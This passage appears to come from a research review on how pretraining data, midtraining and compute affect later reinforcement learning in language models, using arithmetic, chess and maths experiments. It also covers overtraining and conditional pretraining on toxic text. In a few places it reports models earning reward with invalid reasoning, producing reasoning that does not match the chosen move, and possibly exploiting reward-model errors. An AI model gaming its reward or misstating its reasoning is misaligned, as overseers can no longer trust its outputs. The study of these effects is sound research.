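Zhang and colleagues used a problem generator that first builds a network of quantities, each calculated from others by basic arithmetic, and then turns the network into a story. The same network can become a problem about animals in a zoo or about schools in a city. The number of arithmetic operations sets the difficulty. Because every intermediate value is known, the program can check a model's working line by line, and the evaluation counts a solution as correct only if all the steps and the final answer are right.

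In the experiment on exposure, pretraining covered zoo problems with 2 to 20 operations, plus a varying share of school problems with only two operations. Reinforcement learning then used zoo and school problems equally, at every difficulty. When school problems made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, reinforcement learning failed to teach the harder school problems. At 1%, roughly 100 million tokens, it succeeded even on those with 20 operations, with gains of up to 60% in pass@128 (at least one right answer in 128 samples). Coverage theory would predict the failures at 0% and 0.1%.

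The 1% figure depends on what the examples contain. In a separate experiment, school problems again made up only 0.1% of the pretraining data but spanned all difficulties, and the model transferred much of its skill to school problems even when reinforcement learning used none of them. Transfer also depends on the reinforcement learning data. After pretraining on data with 1% simple school problems, reinforcement learning on data with at most 1% school problems gave little transfer, while 10% raised pass@128 on school problems by more than 76 points.

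Bansal and colleagues tested how the amount of pretraining affects later reinforcement learning. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, saved copies (checkpoints) along the way, and applied reinforcement learning to each one. On GSM8K, a benchmark of school-level word problems, reinforcement learning worked from the 4-billion-token checkpoint onwards. At that checkpoint, it raised pass@1 from about 2% to about 18%. A common rule of thumb, about 20 tokens per parameter, recommends 20 billion tokens for a model of this size. From 10 billion tokens onwards, reinforcement learning alone did about as well as the standard sequence of SFT then reinforcement learning, when SFT used one solution per question.

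However, the result at 4 billion tokens comes from runs that succeeded. Between 4 and 10 billion tokens, some runs failed for no visible reason except the random seed. In one pair of runs from the same checkpoint, the training rewards were almost identical, but the failed run's reward on held-out problems levelled off at 10%, the credit for a wrong answer in the right format. The pretraining mix was about 20% maths, far more than ordinary web text contains, so 4 billion tokens of a typical corpus would probably not be enough.

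### Problems at the edge of the model's ability

Zhang and colleagues also varied the difficulty of the problems used in reinforcement learning. They pretrained a model on problems with 2 to 10 operations. Given 128 attempts at each problem, it could solve nearly all problems in that range, some with 11 to 14 operations, and almost none with 15 to 20. They then ran reinforcement learning on about 200,000 problems from one of four difficulty ranges.

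On problems within the pretraining range, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128. Training on harder problems, with 11 to 14 operations, raised pass@128 in that range and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which neither training stage had included. The largest gain was 42%. Training on problems with 17 to 20 operations made little progress because correct answers were too rare, and training on the easiest set stalled because the model already solved most of those problems. The paper calls the intermediate range the model's "edge of competence" and recommends training on problems that the model fails on one attempt but solves within many.

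Pretraining data can move this edge. In another experiment, reinforcement learning always used problems with 11 to 14 operations, while the share of harder problems in pretraining varied from almost nothing to half. Models pretrained on more hard problems performed better both before and after reinforcement learning. But the gain from reinforcement learning was largest, at more than 22 points of pass@128 on the hardest problems, when hard problems made up 20% of the pretraining data. Above that share, pretraining had already taught more of what reinforcement learning would have added. The dataset that produces the largest gain from reinforcement learning may therefore not produce the best final model.

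### More data or a larger model

Bansal and colleagues found that reinforcement learning alone did worse than SFT followed by reinforcement learning on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, at checkpoints throughout pretraining. They pretrained two more models to see what would help. One had 4 billion parameters and was trained on the same 50 billion tokens. The other kept the original 1 billion parameters but was trained on about 10 billion extra tokens of maths and reasoning.

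The larger model scored higher than the original before and after reinforcement learning, but it did not gain more from the training. The model with extra maths gained substantially more, and for that model reinforcement learning alone now matched SFT. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so the extra-maths model needed less than a third of the larger model's pretraining compute.

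The added text closely resembled the test, though, with more than a billion tokens of generated solutions to MATH-style problems. The result therefore supports matching pretraining text to the later task, as Liu and colleagues found for midtraining and fine-tuning, more than it supports using better text in general. It also concerns each model's gain over its starting score, not its final score.

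Bansal and colleagues suggest measuring a checkpoint's pass@k before running reinforcement learning, since checkpoints with a higher pass@k beforehand generally had a higher one afterwards. This pattern would appear even if reinforcement learning added the same amount to every checkpoint. So the test can identify a checkpoint likely to perform well after reinforcement learning, but it is less useful for predicting how much the checkpoint will improve.

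Sampling more answers per question did not make up for a weak starting model. Training with 5 or 64 answers per question led to similar final scores, even on questions the model had solved at most 8 times in 64 attempts. The model needed fewer questions to improve with 64 answers, but generally needed less compute with 5.

### Predicting the result from the pretraining loss

Shen and colleagues used chess to measure the connection between the stages more precisely. They represented games as sequences of moves, with a vocabulary of only 81 tokens. In SFT, the models learned to write out several possible continuations of a game before choosing a move. Reinforcement learning then used puzzles with one correct line of play, and a model received no reward if it made any wrong move. The main analysis covers 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning, with models of 20, 50, 200 and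 680 million parameters.

For each run, they fitted a straight line to pass@1 against the logarithm of the compute spent on reinforcement learning:

$$R(C) = R_{\text{ref}} + B\,\log_{10}\frac{C}{C_{\text{ref}}}$$

$C$ is the number of arithmetic operations used for reinforcement learning, $C_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed reference amount of $10^{20}$ operations, and $R_{\text{ref}}$ is the fitted pass@1 at that amount. The slope $B$ is the improvement from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute. Both $R_{\text{ref}}$ and $B$ could be predicted from pretraining.

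The level $R_{\text{ref}}$ followed the pretraining loss, measured on games that the model had not seen. On puzzles of medium difficulty, the rank correlation between loss and later performance was −0.93 at the lowest reference compute and −0.99 at the highest. The fitted relationship at $10^{20}$ operations is

$$R_{\text{ref}} \approx 0.031 + 129.9\,e^{-12.85L}$$

where $L$ is the pretraining loss. A fall in loss from 0.55 to 0.50 would raise the predicted pass@1 from 14% to 24%.

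The slope $B$ rose with the number of pretraining tokens (correlation 0.84). In the fitted model, ten times as many pretraining tokens add about 1.7 percentage points to the gain from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute. Model size had a smaller effect. Longer pretraining therefore gave reinforcement learning a better start and made it improve faster.

Shen and colleagues checked the formula by predicting each run from the other 35. The typical error was 1.9 percentage points when they used only the planned model size and token count, and 1.0 when they used the measured loss. When they predicted all the runs of the largest model from smaller ones, the error rose to 4.8 points. The linear trend also can't continue indefinitely, because pass@1 cannot exceed 100%. Strong models were already levelling off on the easy puzzles.

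Only the 20-million-parameter runs lasted long enough to estimate where they would level off. These estimated ceilings ranged from 12% to 47% and were higher for checkpoints with lower pretraining loss. This supports Lambert's remark that base models determine the ceiling, but the evidence comes from only ten runs of one very small model.

The same pattern appeared in maths. Shen and colleagues pretrained a 1-billion-parameter language model on up to 200 billion tokens, most of them from a maths corpus, and took 14 checkpoints through SFT and reinforcement learning. Later checkpoints reached higher scores and improved faster. All 14 came from one pretraining run, in which the loss fell as the token count rose, so this experiment can't separate the effect of lower loss from the effect of more tokens.

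These experiments varied the amount of pretraining text but not its quality. They do not show that the dataset with the lowest loss is best, because losses on different text are not comparable. Chen and colleagues had also found that loss can improve while coverage gets worse. The close relationship in chess held for similar models trained on the same kind of data.

Supervised fine-tuning between pretraining and reinforcement learning can also matter. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu, 2026) studied this in chess with a 7-billion-parameter model. Several measurements taken after fine-tuning, including hallucination rates and reasoning quality, predicted performance after reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning on the best move alone led to the strongest play, but reinforcement learning then produced written reasoning that did not match the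 chosen move. Fine-tuning on sequences of several moves led to comparable play, and the reasoning matched the chosen move.

### Dividing compute between the stages

Zhang and colleagues compared midtraining and reinforcement learning under a fixed compute budget. They estimated that one reinforcement learning problem with six sampled answers takes as much compute as training on about 20,000 tokens of text. Both stages used mainly problems with 11 to 14 operations, and midtraining included the worked solutions.

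On problems with 11 to 14 operations, spending 80% of the budget on midtraining and 20% on reinforcement learning gave the best pass@1. On problems with 15 to 20 operations, which were outside the range of either stage, the reverse split did best, and midtraining followed by reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8%. With a budget equivalent to 4.2 billion tokens of midtraining, the mix weighted towards reinforcement learning had the best pass@128 on these harder problems. At 8.4 billion and above, reinforcement learning alone had the best pass@128, although the mix still had the better pass@1.

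This form of midtraining is also unusually close to the reinforcement learning task, because the model imitates full solutions to the same kind of problem. In a public training recipe, it would look more like supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on a very large set of examples.

In chess, the best share of compute to devote to reinforcement learning grew with the total budget. In the best-performing runs of the 20-million-parameter model, that share rose from 5% to 32%. The fitted formula gives about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters and 28% for one with 680 million, each at the budget where that size becomes the best choice. Shen and colleagues found that when compute was limited, further pretraining usually helped more than starting reinforcement learning earlier.

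Bansal and colleagues showed that reinforcement learning can work after only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, but they trained every run until it stopped improving, however much compute that took. Their result is therefore compatible with the chess experiment, which suggests that early reinforcement learning is often a poor use of a limited compute budget.

### Whether reinforcement learning only sharpens the base model

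The strongest case that reinforcement learning adds little of its own comes from released models. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, on maths, code and visual reasoning. The tuned models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models caught up and overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On the maths benchmark Minerva, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its tuned version within 128 attempts. In one training run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts (pass@256) fell.

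Reinforcement learning can raise average pass@1 while lowering average pass@128. Suppose a base model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 2% of the time, and training raises the first rate to 90% but lowers the second to zero. Average pass@1 rises from 16% to 45%, while average pass@128 falls from about 96% to 50%. This is usually called sharpening, because the model concentrates probability on answers that were already fairly likely and loses some of the rare ones.

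A base model might reach a correct final answer by luck in so many attempts, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems that the models had solved. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the tuned model for 23 of 25. On a harder competition set, the base model could also solve nearly all the problems that the tuned model solved. Raising the randomness of the tuned model's sampling closed only part of the gap with the base model. Adding a KL penalty towards the original model left pass@1 about the same and lowered pass@128.

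Yue and colleagues concluded that the base model sets the limit on what current reinforcement learning can achieve. Training the model to imitate a stronger one, by contrast, raised its scores however many attempts it was allowed. They left open whether much longer reinforcement learning would change the result.

In the arithmetic experiments, Zhang and colleagues reproduced this finding only on problems within the pretraining range, where reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but not pass@128, as the sharpening account predicts. On problems with 15 to 20 operations, the base model almost never succeeded in 128 attempts, and reinforcement learning on slightly easier problems raised its pass@128. They argue that the benchmarks used as evidence against reinforcement learning mostly test skills that pretraining had already covered well.

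Bansal and colleagues instead attribute sharpening to SFT. In their standard sequence, SFT raised pass@32 considerably, and reinforcement learning then lowered it slightly. When they skipped SFT and applied reinforcement learning directly to the same checkpoint, both pass@1 and pass@32 rose. They argue that SFT has already trained the model on solutions to the training questions, so reinforcement learning mostly refines those solutions instead of finding others.

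This can't be the whole explanation, because the maths runs that Yue and colleagues examined also applied reinforcement learning directly to base models and still showed sharpening. The pretraining data for the released base models may have included many worked answers, which could have had the effect of SFT. The number of attempts also differs. In the released models, the base often overtook the tuned version only after tens or hundreds of attempts, which a test limited to 32 attempts could miss.

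In chess, Shen and colleagues could look at the probability of every legal move. If reinforcement learning only sharpened the SFT policy evenly, the new policy would have the form

$$\pi_{\text{RL}}(a\mid s) \propto \pi_{\text{SFT}}(a\mid s)^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha > 1$$

where $s$ is the position on the board and $a$ is a move. They fitted this formula to a 50-million-parameter model. After 750 training steps the best value of $\alpha$ was 1.35, so there was some sharpening on average, but applying it to the SFT policy removed only 17% of the difference between the two policies.

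On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that were already among the model's top three. On hard puzzles, it more often lifted a correct move into the top three from a probability below 5%, but it also more often strengthened a wrong move that the model already preferred. In one hard puzzle, the pretrained model gave about 95% of its probability to a wrong move and almost none to the correct move, which ranked first after reinforcement learning.

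These rare moves are weaker evidence against the sharpening claim than they may appear, because a move with a 4% chance would turn up at least once in 128 samples about 99.5% of the time. By the pass@k standard, the model could already find it. For the larger chess models, pass@16 on whole puzzles hardly changed during reinforcement learning, and extra pretraining was often the better way to raise it. The chess results show that reinforcement learning does more than sharpen evenly, but they provide little evidence that it widened the set of puzzles these models could solve.

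The arithmetic results are harder to fit into the sharpening account, though the disagreement depends partly on what counts as new. Suppose a problem needs 15 steps and a model gets each one right 60% of the time, independently. It solves the whole problem about once in 2,000 attempts, and its pass@128 is 6%. If training raises the reliability of each step to 80%, pass@128 becomes 99%. The model has only become more consistent at single steps it could already do, but it will now almost certainly solve the whole problem within 128 attempts, where before it would almost certainly have failed.

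On this reading, the model learns the individual steps in pretraining, and reinforcement learning can then make long combinations of them practical. This reading also explains why simple school problems were enough to prepare the model for hard ones, as long as it had seen the zoo versions at every difficulty.

### Combining imitation and reinforcement learning in each update

Bansal and colleagues used a training set with about 23 solutions per question. SFT on all of these solutions gave a higher pass@8 and pass@32 than reinforcement learning did, so imitation can widen the range of problems a model can solve if the examples are varied enough. But SFT lowered average scores on six benchmarks outside maths by 4 to 8 percentage points, whether it used one solution per question or all of them. Reinforcement learning left those scores almost unchanged.

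They therefore tried using both at once. At each training step, one batch of sampled answers produces a reinforcement learning update, and a separate batch of example solutions produces an SFT update. Both start from the same parameters $\theta$, and the model moves by their average:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\Delta_{\text{RL}} + \Delta_{\text{SFT}}\big)$$

Each objective has its own optimiser state, the running statistics that set the size of updates, so that large gradients from one objective do not distort the updates for the other.

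With one example solution per question, this method had the best pass@32 at every checkpoint tested, and its scores outside maths stayed close to the base model's. Its pass@1 was lower than that of reinforcement learning alone or SFT alone. It would therefore be more suitable when something can pick the best of many answers than when a user sees only the first. Bansal and colleagues used equal weights throughout and did not test whether a different balance would recover the lost pass@1.

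### How far the results apply to human preferences

The largest model in these experiments had 4 billion parameters, and the tasks were arithmetic, competition maths and chess. Shen and colleagues warn against using their fitted numbers to predict the behaviour of ordinary language models. The same caution applies to the 1% exposure threshold because it comes from problems that all share one artificial structure.

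When every sampled answer is wrong, a pass-or-fail check gives the model nothing to learn from, but a reward model can still rank the answers, so training can reinforce the least bad one. RLHF may therefore start to change a weak model's behaviour sooner than these experiments suggest. Whether the change is an improvement depends on how accurately the reward model ranks poor answers, and none of these experiments used a reward model that could rank them wrongly.

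The closest these experiments come to human feedback is a flawed automatic check. When Zhang and colleagues rewarded only the final answer, the model could earn full reward with invalid reasoning. Adding a reward for correct steps raised pass@1 on the hardest problems by 4% to 5% and reduced reasoning errors. This reward required knowing the correct value of every step, but people comparing two essays or two pieces of advice have no such values to check against.

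## Experiments on existing base models and their checkpoints

Researchers can avoid most of the cost of pretraining by starting from a released base model or one of its intermediate checkpoints. They change or extend its offline training in several ways, then apply the same post-training to every version. This lets them study models of a realistic size, but they usually don't know what data the original model was pretrained on.

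Any consistent difference between versions of one base model comes from the added training. The size of that difference may still depend on the hidden pretraining data, since text that helps one base model may do nothing for another whose developer already used something similar. The reinforcement learning in these experiments mainly uses automatic checks, usually in maths, rather than human preferences.

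### Midtraining Llama to learn like Qwen

*OctoThinker* investigates why reinforcement learning recipes that improved Alibaba's Qwen models did little for Meta's Llama models, a difference several groups found in 2025. It trained Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B with the same algorithm on the same competition problems. Qwen improved on easy and hard benchmarks, and its correct answers gradually grew longer. Llama gained little and got worse on GSM8K. It typically gave a final answer first, then repeated itself until it reached the 4,096-token limit.

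The team then midtrained Llama on different data mixtures, normally with 20 billion tokens each, and repeated the reinforcement learning. The results depended heavily on the quality of the mathematical web text. Midtraining on a corpus called FineMath-4plus led to only marginal gains after reinforcement learning, and the runaway repetition continued. MegaMath-Web-Pro and the team's own larger version of it led to large gains. Before reinforcement learning, the models trained on the three corpora had performed much more similarly.

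"Quality" here includes rewriting as well as careful selection. To build the larger corpus, the team had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model grade sample pages for their usefulness in studying maths, trained a small classifier on the grades to select pages, and then had the Llama model rewrite the selected pages. Some of the benefit may come from the rewriting.

Replacing 10% of the web text with questions and short worked answers did not improve results after reinforcement learning. Long worked answers, which included second thoughts and corrections, helped considerably but made training unstable, with sudden drops in performance and rapidly lengthening responses. Adding 1% of general instruction data made the short answers helpful after about 200 steps of reinforcement learning, but did not stabilize training with long answers. Preventing the instability required changing the prompt and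 raising the length limit in stages.

To vary the amount of midtraining data, the researchers took checkpoints at 20, 70 and 100 billion tokens from a single run. The 70- and 100-billion-token checkpoints scored about the same before reinforcement learning, but the 100-billion-token one did better afterwards. Ordinary benchmarks of the base model therefore did not measure all of the benefit of the extra text.

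The 3-billion-parameter Llama model, trained with a final recipe of 220 billion tokens, matched Qwen2.5-3B after reinforcement learning. Long worked reasoning made up 30% of the mixture in the last 20 billion tokens, and half of it came from a dataset distilled from DeepSeek's models. Offline training can evidently close the gap, but the experiment doesn't show whether Qwen's advantage came from similar data.

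### Other base models

In *PRISM*, Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) tried a similar approach on seven base models from four families, with 3 to 24 billion parameters. Midtraining on about 27 billion tokens, followed by reinforcement learning, raised the average over six reasoning benchmarks from under 12 to between 29 and 42. Reinforcement learning applied directly to most of the base models left their scores near zero on AIME, a hard maths competition. The comparison does not equalise compute, so it can't show that midtraining is the best use of a given budget.

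The more informative result is that reinforcement learning added 17 to 28 points on GPQA-Diamond, a set of expert-level science questions, when midtraining had included science data. Changing the mix of problems used in reinforcement learning moved the overall average by less than 2 points.

Such gains don't appear everywhere. In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026), any amount of midtraining by imitation lowered the scores of Qwen3-8B-Base, while midtraining that included reinforcement learning raised its average from 35.7% to 36.6%. Perhaps Qwen's pretraining had already covered most of what the imitation data could teach, but outsiders can't check this. By contrast, *Kimi-Dev* (2025) reports that a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model got steadily better at fixing software bugs as its midtraining grew from 50 to about 150 billion tokens, with a light round of SFT after midtraining.

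A higher score after reinforcement learning can also come from a better starting point rather than a greater capacity to learn from rewards. *ReMiT* found that the gains from its midtraining method on OLMo-1B, an early model from the Olmo family, lasted through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) compared a model midtrained for software work with its base after identical SFT and 20 steps of reinforcement learning. The midtrained model started about two points ahead on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, and kept that lead. The comparison used one seed and few steps, so it shows only that the lead lasted through the start of reinforcement learning.

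### Reasoning habits in the base model

*OctoThinker* changed billions of tokens at once, so it is hard to tell what Llama had been missing. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) tested one specific explanation using Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player given 25, 30, 3 and 4 can reach 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

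Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B began with similarly low scores. After 250 steps of the same reinforcement learning, Qwen reached about 60% and Llama about 30%. The researchers used another language model to look for four habits in the written reasoning:

- checking a result
- abandoning a failing approach (backtracking)
- setting intermediate goals
- working backwards from the target

Qwen showed all four more often than Llama before any reinforcement learning, and its improvement coincided with more checking and backtracking.

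Qwen and Llama differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to establish a cause, so the team fine-tuned Llama on a small set of Countdown solutions that displayed the habits. After reinforcement learning, it matched or exceeded Qwen. When the fine-tuning examples were the same length but filled with placeholder text, Llama scored roughly 30% to 35%, so longer outputs alone did not explain the gain. Examples that displayed the habits but reached wrong answers worked as well as correct ones.

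The last experiment comes closest to a test of pretraining data. The team sorted mathematical web pages by whether they contained the four habits, and had a larger Qwen model rewrite both groups into questions, reasoning and answers. Each set came to 8.3 million tokens, compared with 20 billion in *OctoThinker*. After continued pretraining on the set with the habits, Llama matched Qwen's level once both had gone through reinforcement learning. The other set had the same format and amount of maths but gave little improvement.

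This is good evidence that the habits caused the gains in Countdown, where solving a problem mostly involves trying and discarding combinations. It is weaker evidence about tasks such as writing or giving advice. Even in Countdown, when the fine-tuning examples showed all four habits, reinforcement learning strengthened checking and backtracking while the other two became less common.

### Several ways to solve the same problem

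In *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models*, RRV, Dineen and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can generate data that prepares it for reinforcement learning. They prompted Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to solve GSM8K problems using strategies from George Pólya's book *How to Solve It*, such as working backwards or splitting a problem into simpler ones. For each problem and strategy, they sampled 128 solutions, discarded the wrong ones, and kept the one that a reward model scored highest for following the strategy. They fine-tuned the model on up to 64 solutions per problem before reinforcement learning.

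The paper calls this midtraining, but it is closer to SFT. It uses only worked solutions, and Meta had already post-trained the starting model.

| Preparation | Average pass@64 before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.3% | 44.2% |
| 16 solutions per problem | 47.7% | 48.1% |
| 64 solutions per problem | 48.2% | 47.6% |

The averages cover six maths benchmarks. The model prepared with 16 solutions led by 3.9 points after reinforcement learning, up from 1.4 points beforehand. The lead grew because plain reinforcement learning lowered pass@64, as in the sharpening that Yue and colleagues had described, while the prepared model avoided this loss. The preparation seems to have preserved rare correct answers more than it helped reinforcement learning find new ones.

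RRV and colleagues explain this through a single policy-gradient update. Suppose the model gives the sampled token probability $1-\epsilon$, or else spreads its probability about evenly over $N$ tokens that each begin a different approach. With learning rate $\eta$ and advantage $A$, the sampled token's probability changes by roughly

$$\eta A\,\epsilon^2 \quad\text{(one dominant token)}, \qquad \eta A\,\frac{1}{N}\Big(1-\frac{1}{N}\Big) \quad\text{($N$ likely tokens)}$$

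For $\epsilon = 0.05$ and $N = 4$, the second change is 75 times as large. When a first step leads to failure, a model with several likely first steps shifts probability from that step to the others, while a model that was nearly certain of the step hardly changes.

The number of approaches per problem mattered more than the number of problems. With 7,408 examples in total, 16 solutions to each of 463 problems gave results about 7% better (relative) after reinforcement learning than one solution to each of 7,408 problems.

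Here, though, training on solutions that followed the strategies but ended in wrong answers made the later results worse than plain reinforcement learning on all six benchmarks, the opposite of what Gandhi and colleagues found. The difference may come from the tasks. A wrong Countdown attempt can still demonstrate a sound search, and reinforcement learning on the same game can then correct the arithmetic, whereas a wrong solution to a word problem often demonstrates a wrong method.

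### Overtraining

More midtraining mostly helped in these experiments, but Springer, Goyal and colleagues found a case where more pretraining did harm (*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, 2025). They took checkpoints from OLMo-1B's pretraining and fine-tuned each one on Anthropic-HH, a dataset of assistant dialogues, choosing the best learning rate for each checkpoint.

The base model kept improving as it was pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens. After fine-tuning, however, the 3-trillion-token checkpoint did about 3% worse than the 2.3-trillion-token checkpoint on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following. It also did about 2% worse on standard question-answering and reasoning benchmarks, where it was level with the 1.5-trillion-token checkpoint. The decline began beyond about 2.5 trillion tokens. Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining, although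 the drop was only 2% to 3%. They did not see it in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

Their explanation is that longer pretraining makes a model's parameters more fragile. In small models that they trained themselves, random noise of a fixed size did more damage the longer pretraining had lasted. A simplified linear network shows how this can happen. It learns features one at a time, strongest first. If feature $n$ has strength $\sigma_n$, the network has width $d$, and the noise has standard deviation $\gamma$, then learning that feature changes the error after noise by about

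$$2d\gamma^2\sigma_n - \sigma_n^2$$

The first term is the extra error that noise can cause once the network has learned the feature, and the second is the reduction in error from learning it. With $2d\gamma^2 = 0.5$, learning a feature of strength 1 lowers the error by 0.5, but learning a feature of strength 0.2 raises it by 0.06. Only weak features remain late in training, so learning one raises the error. Fine-tuning makes purposeful changes instead of random ones, but these can also disrupt what the network has already learned.

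The OLMo comparison is confounded because all the checkpoints came from one run with a falling learning rate, so the later ones had trained at lower rates as well as on more tokens. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026) confirms that later checkpoints of several models forget more during fine-tuning, and attributes this more to the falling rate than to the number of tokens. In two models whose developers held the rate constant for most of pretraining, sensitivity to noise stayed flat during that period and rose steeply once the rate fell. In one of them, SmolLM3-3B, forgetting jumped at the same point.

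Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is correlational. The learning rate probably isn't the full explanation, because Springer and colleagues' own small models all finished pretraining at a learning rate of zero and still became more fragile with more tokens.

Patil, Lobacheva and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift*, returned to the OLMo-1B checkpoints and tested two changes to fine-tuning. One mixed in pretraining text, and the other switched gradually from the pretraining loss to the fine-tuning loss. Both reduced the decline seen in later checkpoints.

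### Overtraining and reinforcement learning

These results seem to conflict with those of Shen and colleagues, whose chess and maths models did better after reinforcement learning the longer they had pretrained. But the two sets of experiments hardly overlap. The 1-billion-parameter maths model was trained on at most 200 billion tokens, about 200 per parameter. Overtraining appeared in OLMo-1B at around 2,500 tokens per parameter, but not in the 7-billion-parameter model, which was trained on about 430. Nobody has shown that this ratio is the right measure. If it is, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, at about 170, is far below the level where overtraining appeared, but Llama 3 8B, trained on 15 trillion tokens, is close to it at about 1,900.

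The studies also measured different abilities. Shen and colleagues tested the skill that they had trained with reinforcement learning, whereas much of the decline from overtraining was in abilities that fine-tuning had not targeted. When Springer and colleagues trained OLMo-1B to handle images, its score on image tasks kept rising with longer pretraining, but it also lost more of its other abilities.

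The kind of post-training may matter too. In experiments by Bansal and colleagues, SFT damaged general abilities that reinforcement learning preserved. Runwal and colleagues found that reinforcement learning changed only about 5% of parameters, while midtraining changed more than 90%. A fragile model might therefore lose little ability during reinforcement learning, but SFT usually comes first and may already have done the damage.

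Springer and colleagues left reinforcement learning to future work. An experiment to test it would extend one pretraining run well past 2,500 tokens per parameter and save checkpoints along the way, with and without lowering the learning rate. Each checkpoint would then go through SFT alone, reinforcement learning alone, and both in sequence, followed by tests of the trained task and of unrelated abilities. If late checkpoints declined only after SFT, the problem would lie in imitation. If they declined under all three treatments, longer pretraining would harm RLHF as well. The experiment would also need a version with a learned reward model, because a policy that forgets general knowledge may also learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

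### Predicting the result from existing skills

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, proposes two measurements to take before reinforcement learning. One is how often the model already produces a complete correct solution within a feasible number of attempts. The other is whether it can carry out each step when someone tells it which step to do. For a solution with steps $s_1, \dots, s_m$, the second measure is the success rate on the weakest step:

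$$\hat c = \min_j \Pr(\text{the model carries out } s_j \text{ correctly})$$

If a base model knows the steps and often combines them, reinforcement learning should make its existing solutions more frequent. If it knows the steps but almost never combines them, it may need examples of combinations first. If it lacks a step, it needs more offline training.

Qu tested this on strings of five digits. One operation moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit, keeping only the last digit of the sum. Applying them in that order turns 48213 into 82134 and then 12134. Qu fine-tuned three small models on different selections of examples, then gave them all the same reinforcement learning on sequences of two to four operations. The table gives pass@1 before and after reinforcement learning, with the "after" scores averaged over three runs.

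| Examples used in fine-tuning | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving digits only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Moving digits, plus 300 combinations | 0.3% → 17% | 0.1% → 23% | 0.5% → 40% |
| Both operations, no combinations | 0% → 0% | 0% → 48% | 0% → 0% |
| Both operations, plus 100 combinations | 6% → 45% | 55% → 98% | 5% → 31% |
| Both operations, plus 300 combinations | 75% → 99% | 96% → 99% | 19% → 87% |

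The third row matters most for the idea that reinforcement learning can assemble long solutions from steps that a model already knows. All three models carried out each operation almost perfectly, but two of them learned nothing because they never produced a complete solution that could be rewarded. Gemma improved, although it too had initially scored zero on the 150 test problems with 64 attempts at each. Qu later found that Gemma had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once before reinforcement learning began, which was apparently enough for it to start learning.

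Measuring the steps separately worked less well. In the second row, the models almost always failed when asked only to add three, yet they used that operation inside longer solutions and improved with reinforcement learning. Qu accepts that the experiments do not show that measuring steps adds any predictive power to the rate of complete solutions. However, the examples of combinations were more effective when models knew both operations. With 100 combinations, models that had practised both operations produced some complete solutions and then improved, while models that had practised only one stayed at zero.

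The pass@k check on test problems that Bansal and colleagues suggested would have wrongly ruled out Gemma. Sampling the model's answers to the training prompts gives a better forecast of whether it will encounter any reward.

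## Experiments that vary undesirable text in the pretraining data

The experiments described so far mostly changed the training data to teach a model something. Developers must also decide how to handle text they don't want the model to imitate. Web pages contain insults, home addresses and details of dangerous biology, and the next-token loss rewards a model for predicting all of it. A developer can remove this text, keep it with labels, or leave it in and rely on post-training to suppress what the model learned from it. The evidence conflicts on which option works best, partly because some researchers tested models straight after pretraining and others tested them after further training.

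### Labelling text during pretraining

*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) compared plain next-token training with five objectives that also use a score for each sentence or line of text. The models had 124 million parameters and trained on 3.32 billion tokens, which is small by current standards. The researchers tried to prevent the models from generating toxic text, personal information, and Python code that breaks the language's style guide. Software rather than people scored the text, despite the paper's title. A classifier estimated how likely each sentence was to be toxic, and other tools counted personal details and style errors.

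Filtering is the simplest of the five objectives:

1. Score every sentence in a document and take the average.
2. Discard the document if its average is worse than a threshold.
3. Train on the remaining documents, repeating them until the model has seen as many tokens as in ordinary training.

Conditional training keeps every document:

1. Score every sentence.
2. Put a "good" marker before each sentence that passes a threshold and a "bad" marker before each one that fails.
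3. Train on the marked text with the ordinary next-token loss.
4. When generating text, start with the good marker and set the probability of the bad marker to zero.

The model still reads toxic sentences, but it learns that they follow the bad marker. By Bayes' rule, a perfect model of the marked text would write sentence $x$ after a good marker with probability

$$\pi(x\mid \text{good}) = \frac{\pi(x)\,P(\text{good}\mid x)}{P(\text{good})}$$

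where $\pi(x)$ is the sentence's probability in the original text. This has the same form as the exact solution of the RLHF objective, with $P(\text{good}\mid x)$ in place of the exponentiated reward. Conditional training therefore builds a similar reweighting into pretraining, without sampling any answers.

A model trained only on good sentences would have the same target distribution, but the conditional model is also trained on good sentences that come straight after bad ones, because each sentence has its own marker. This is roughly what the model has to produce when a user is abusive.

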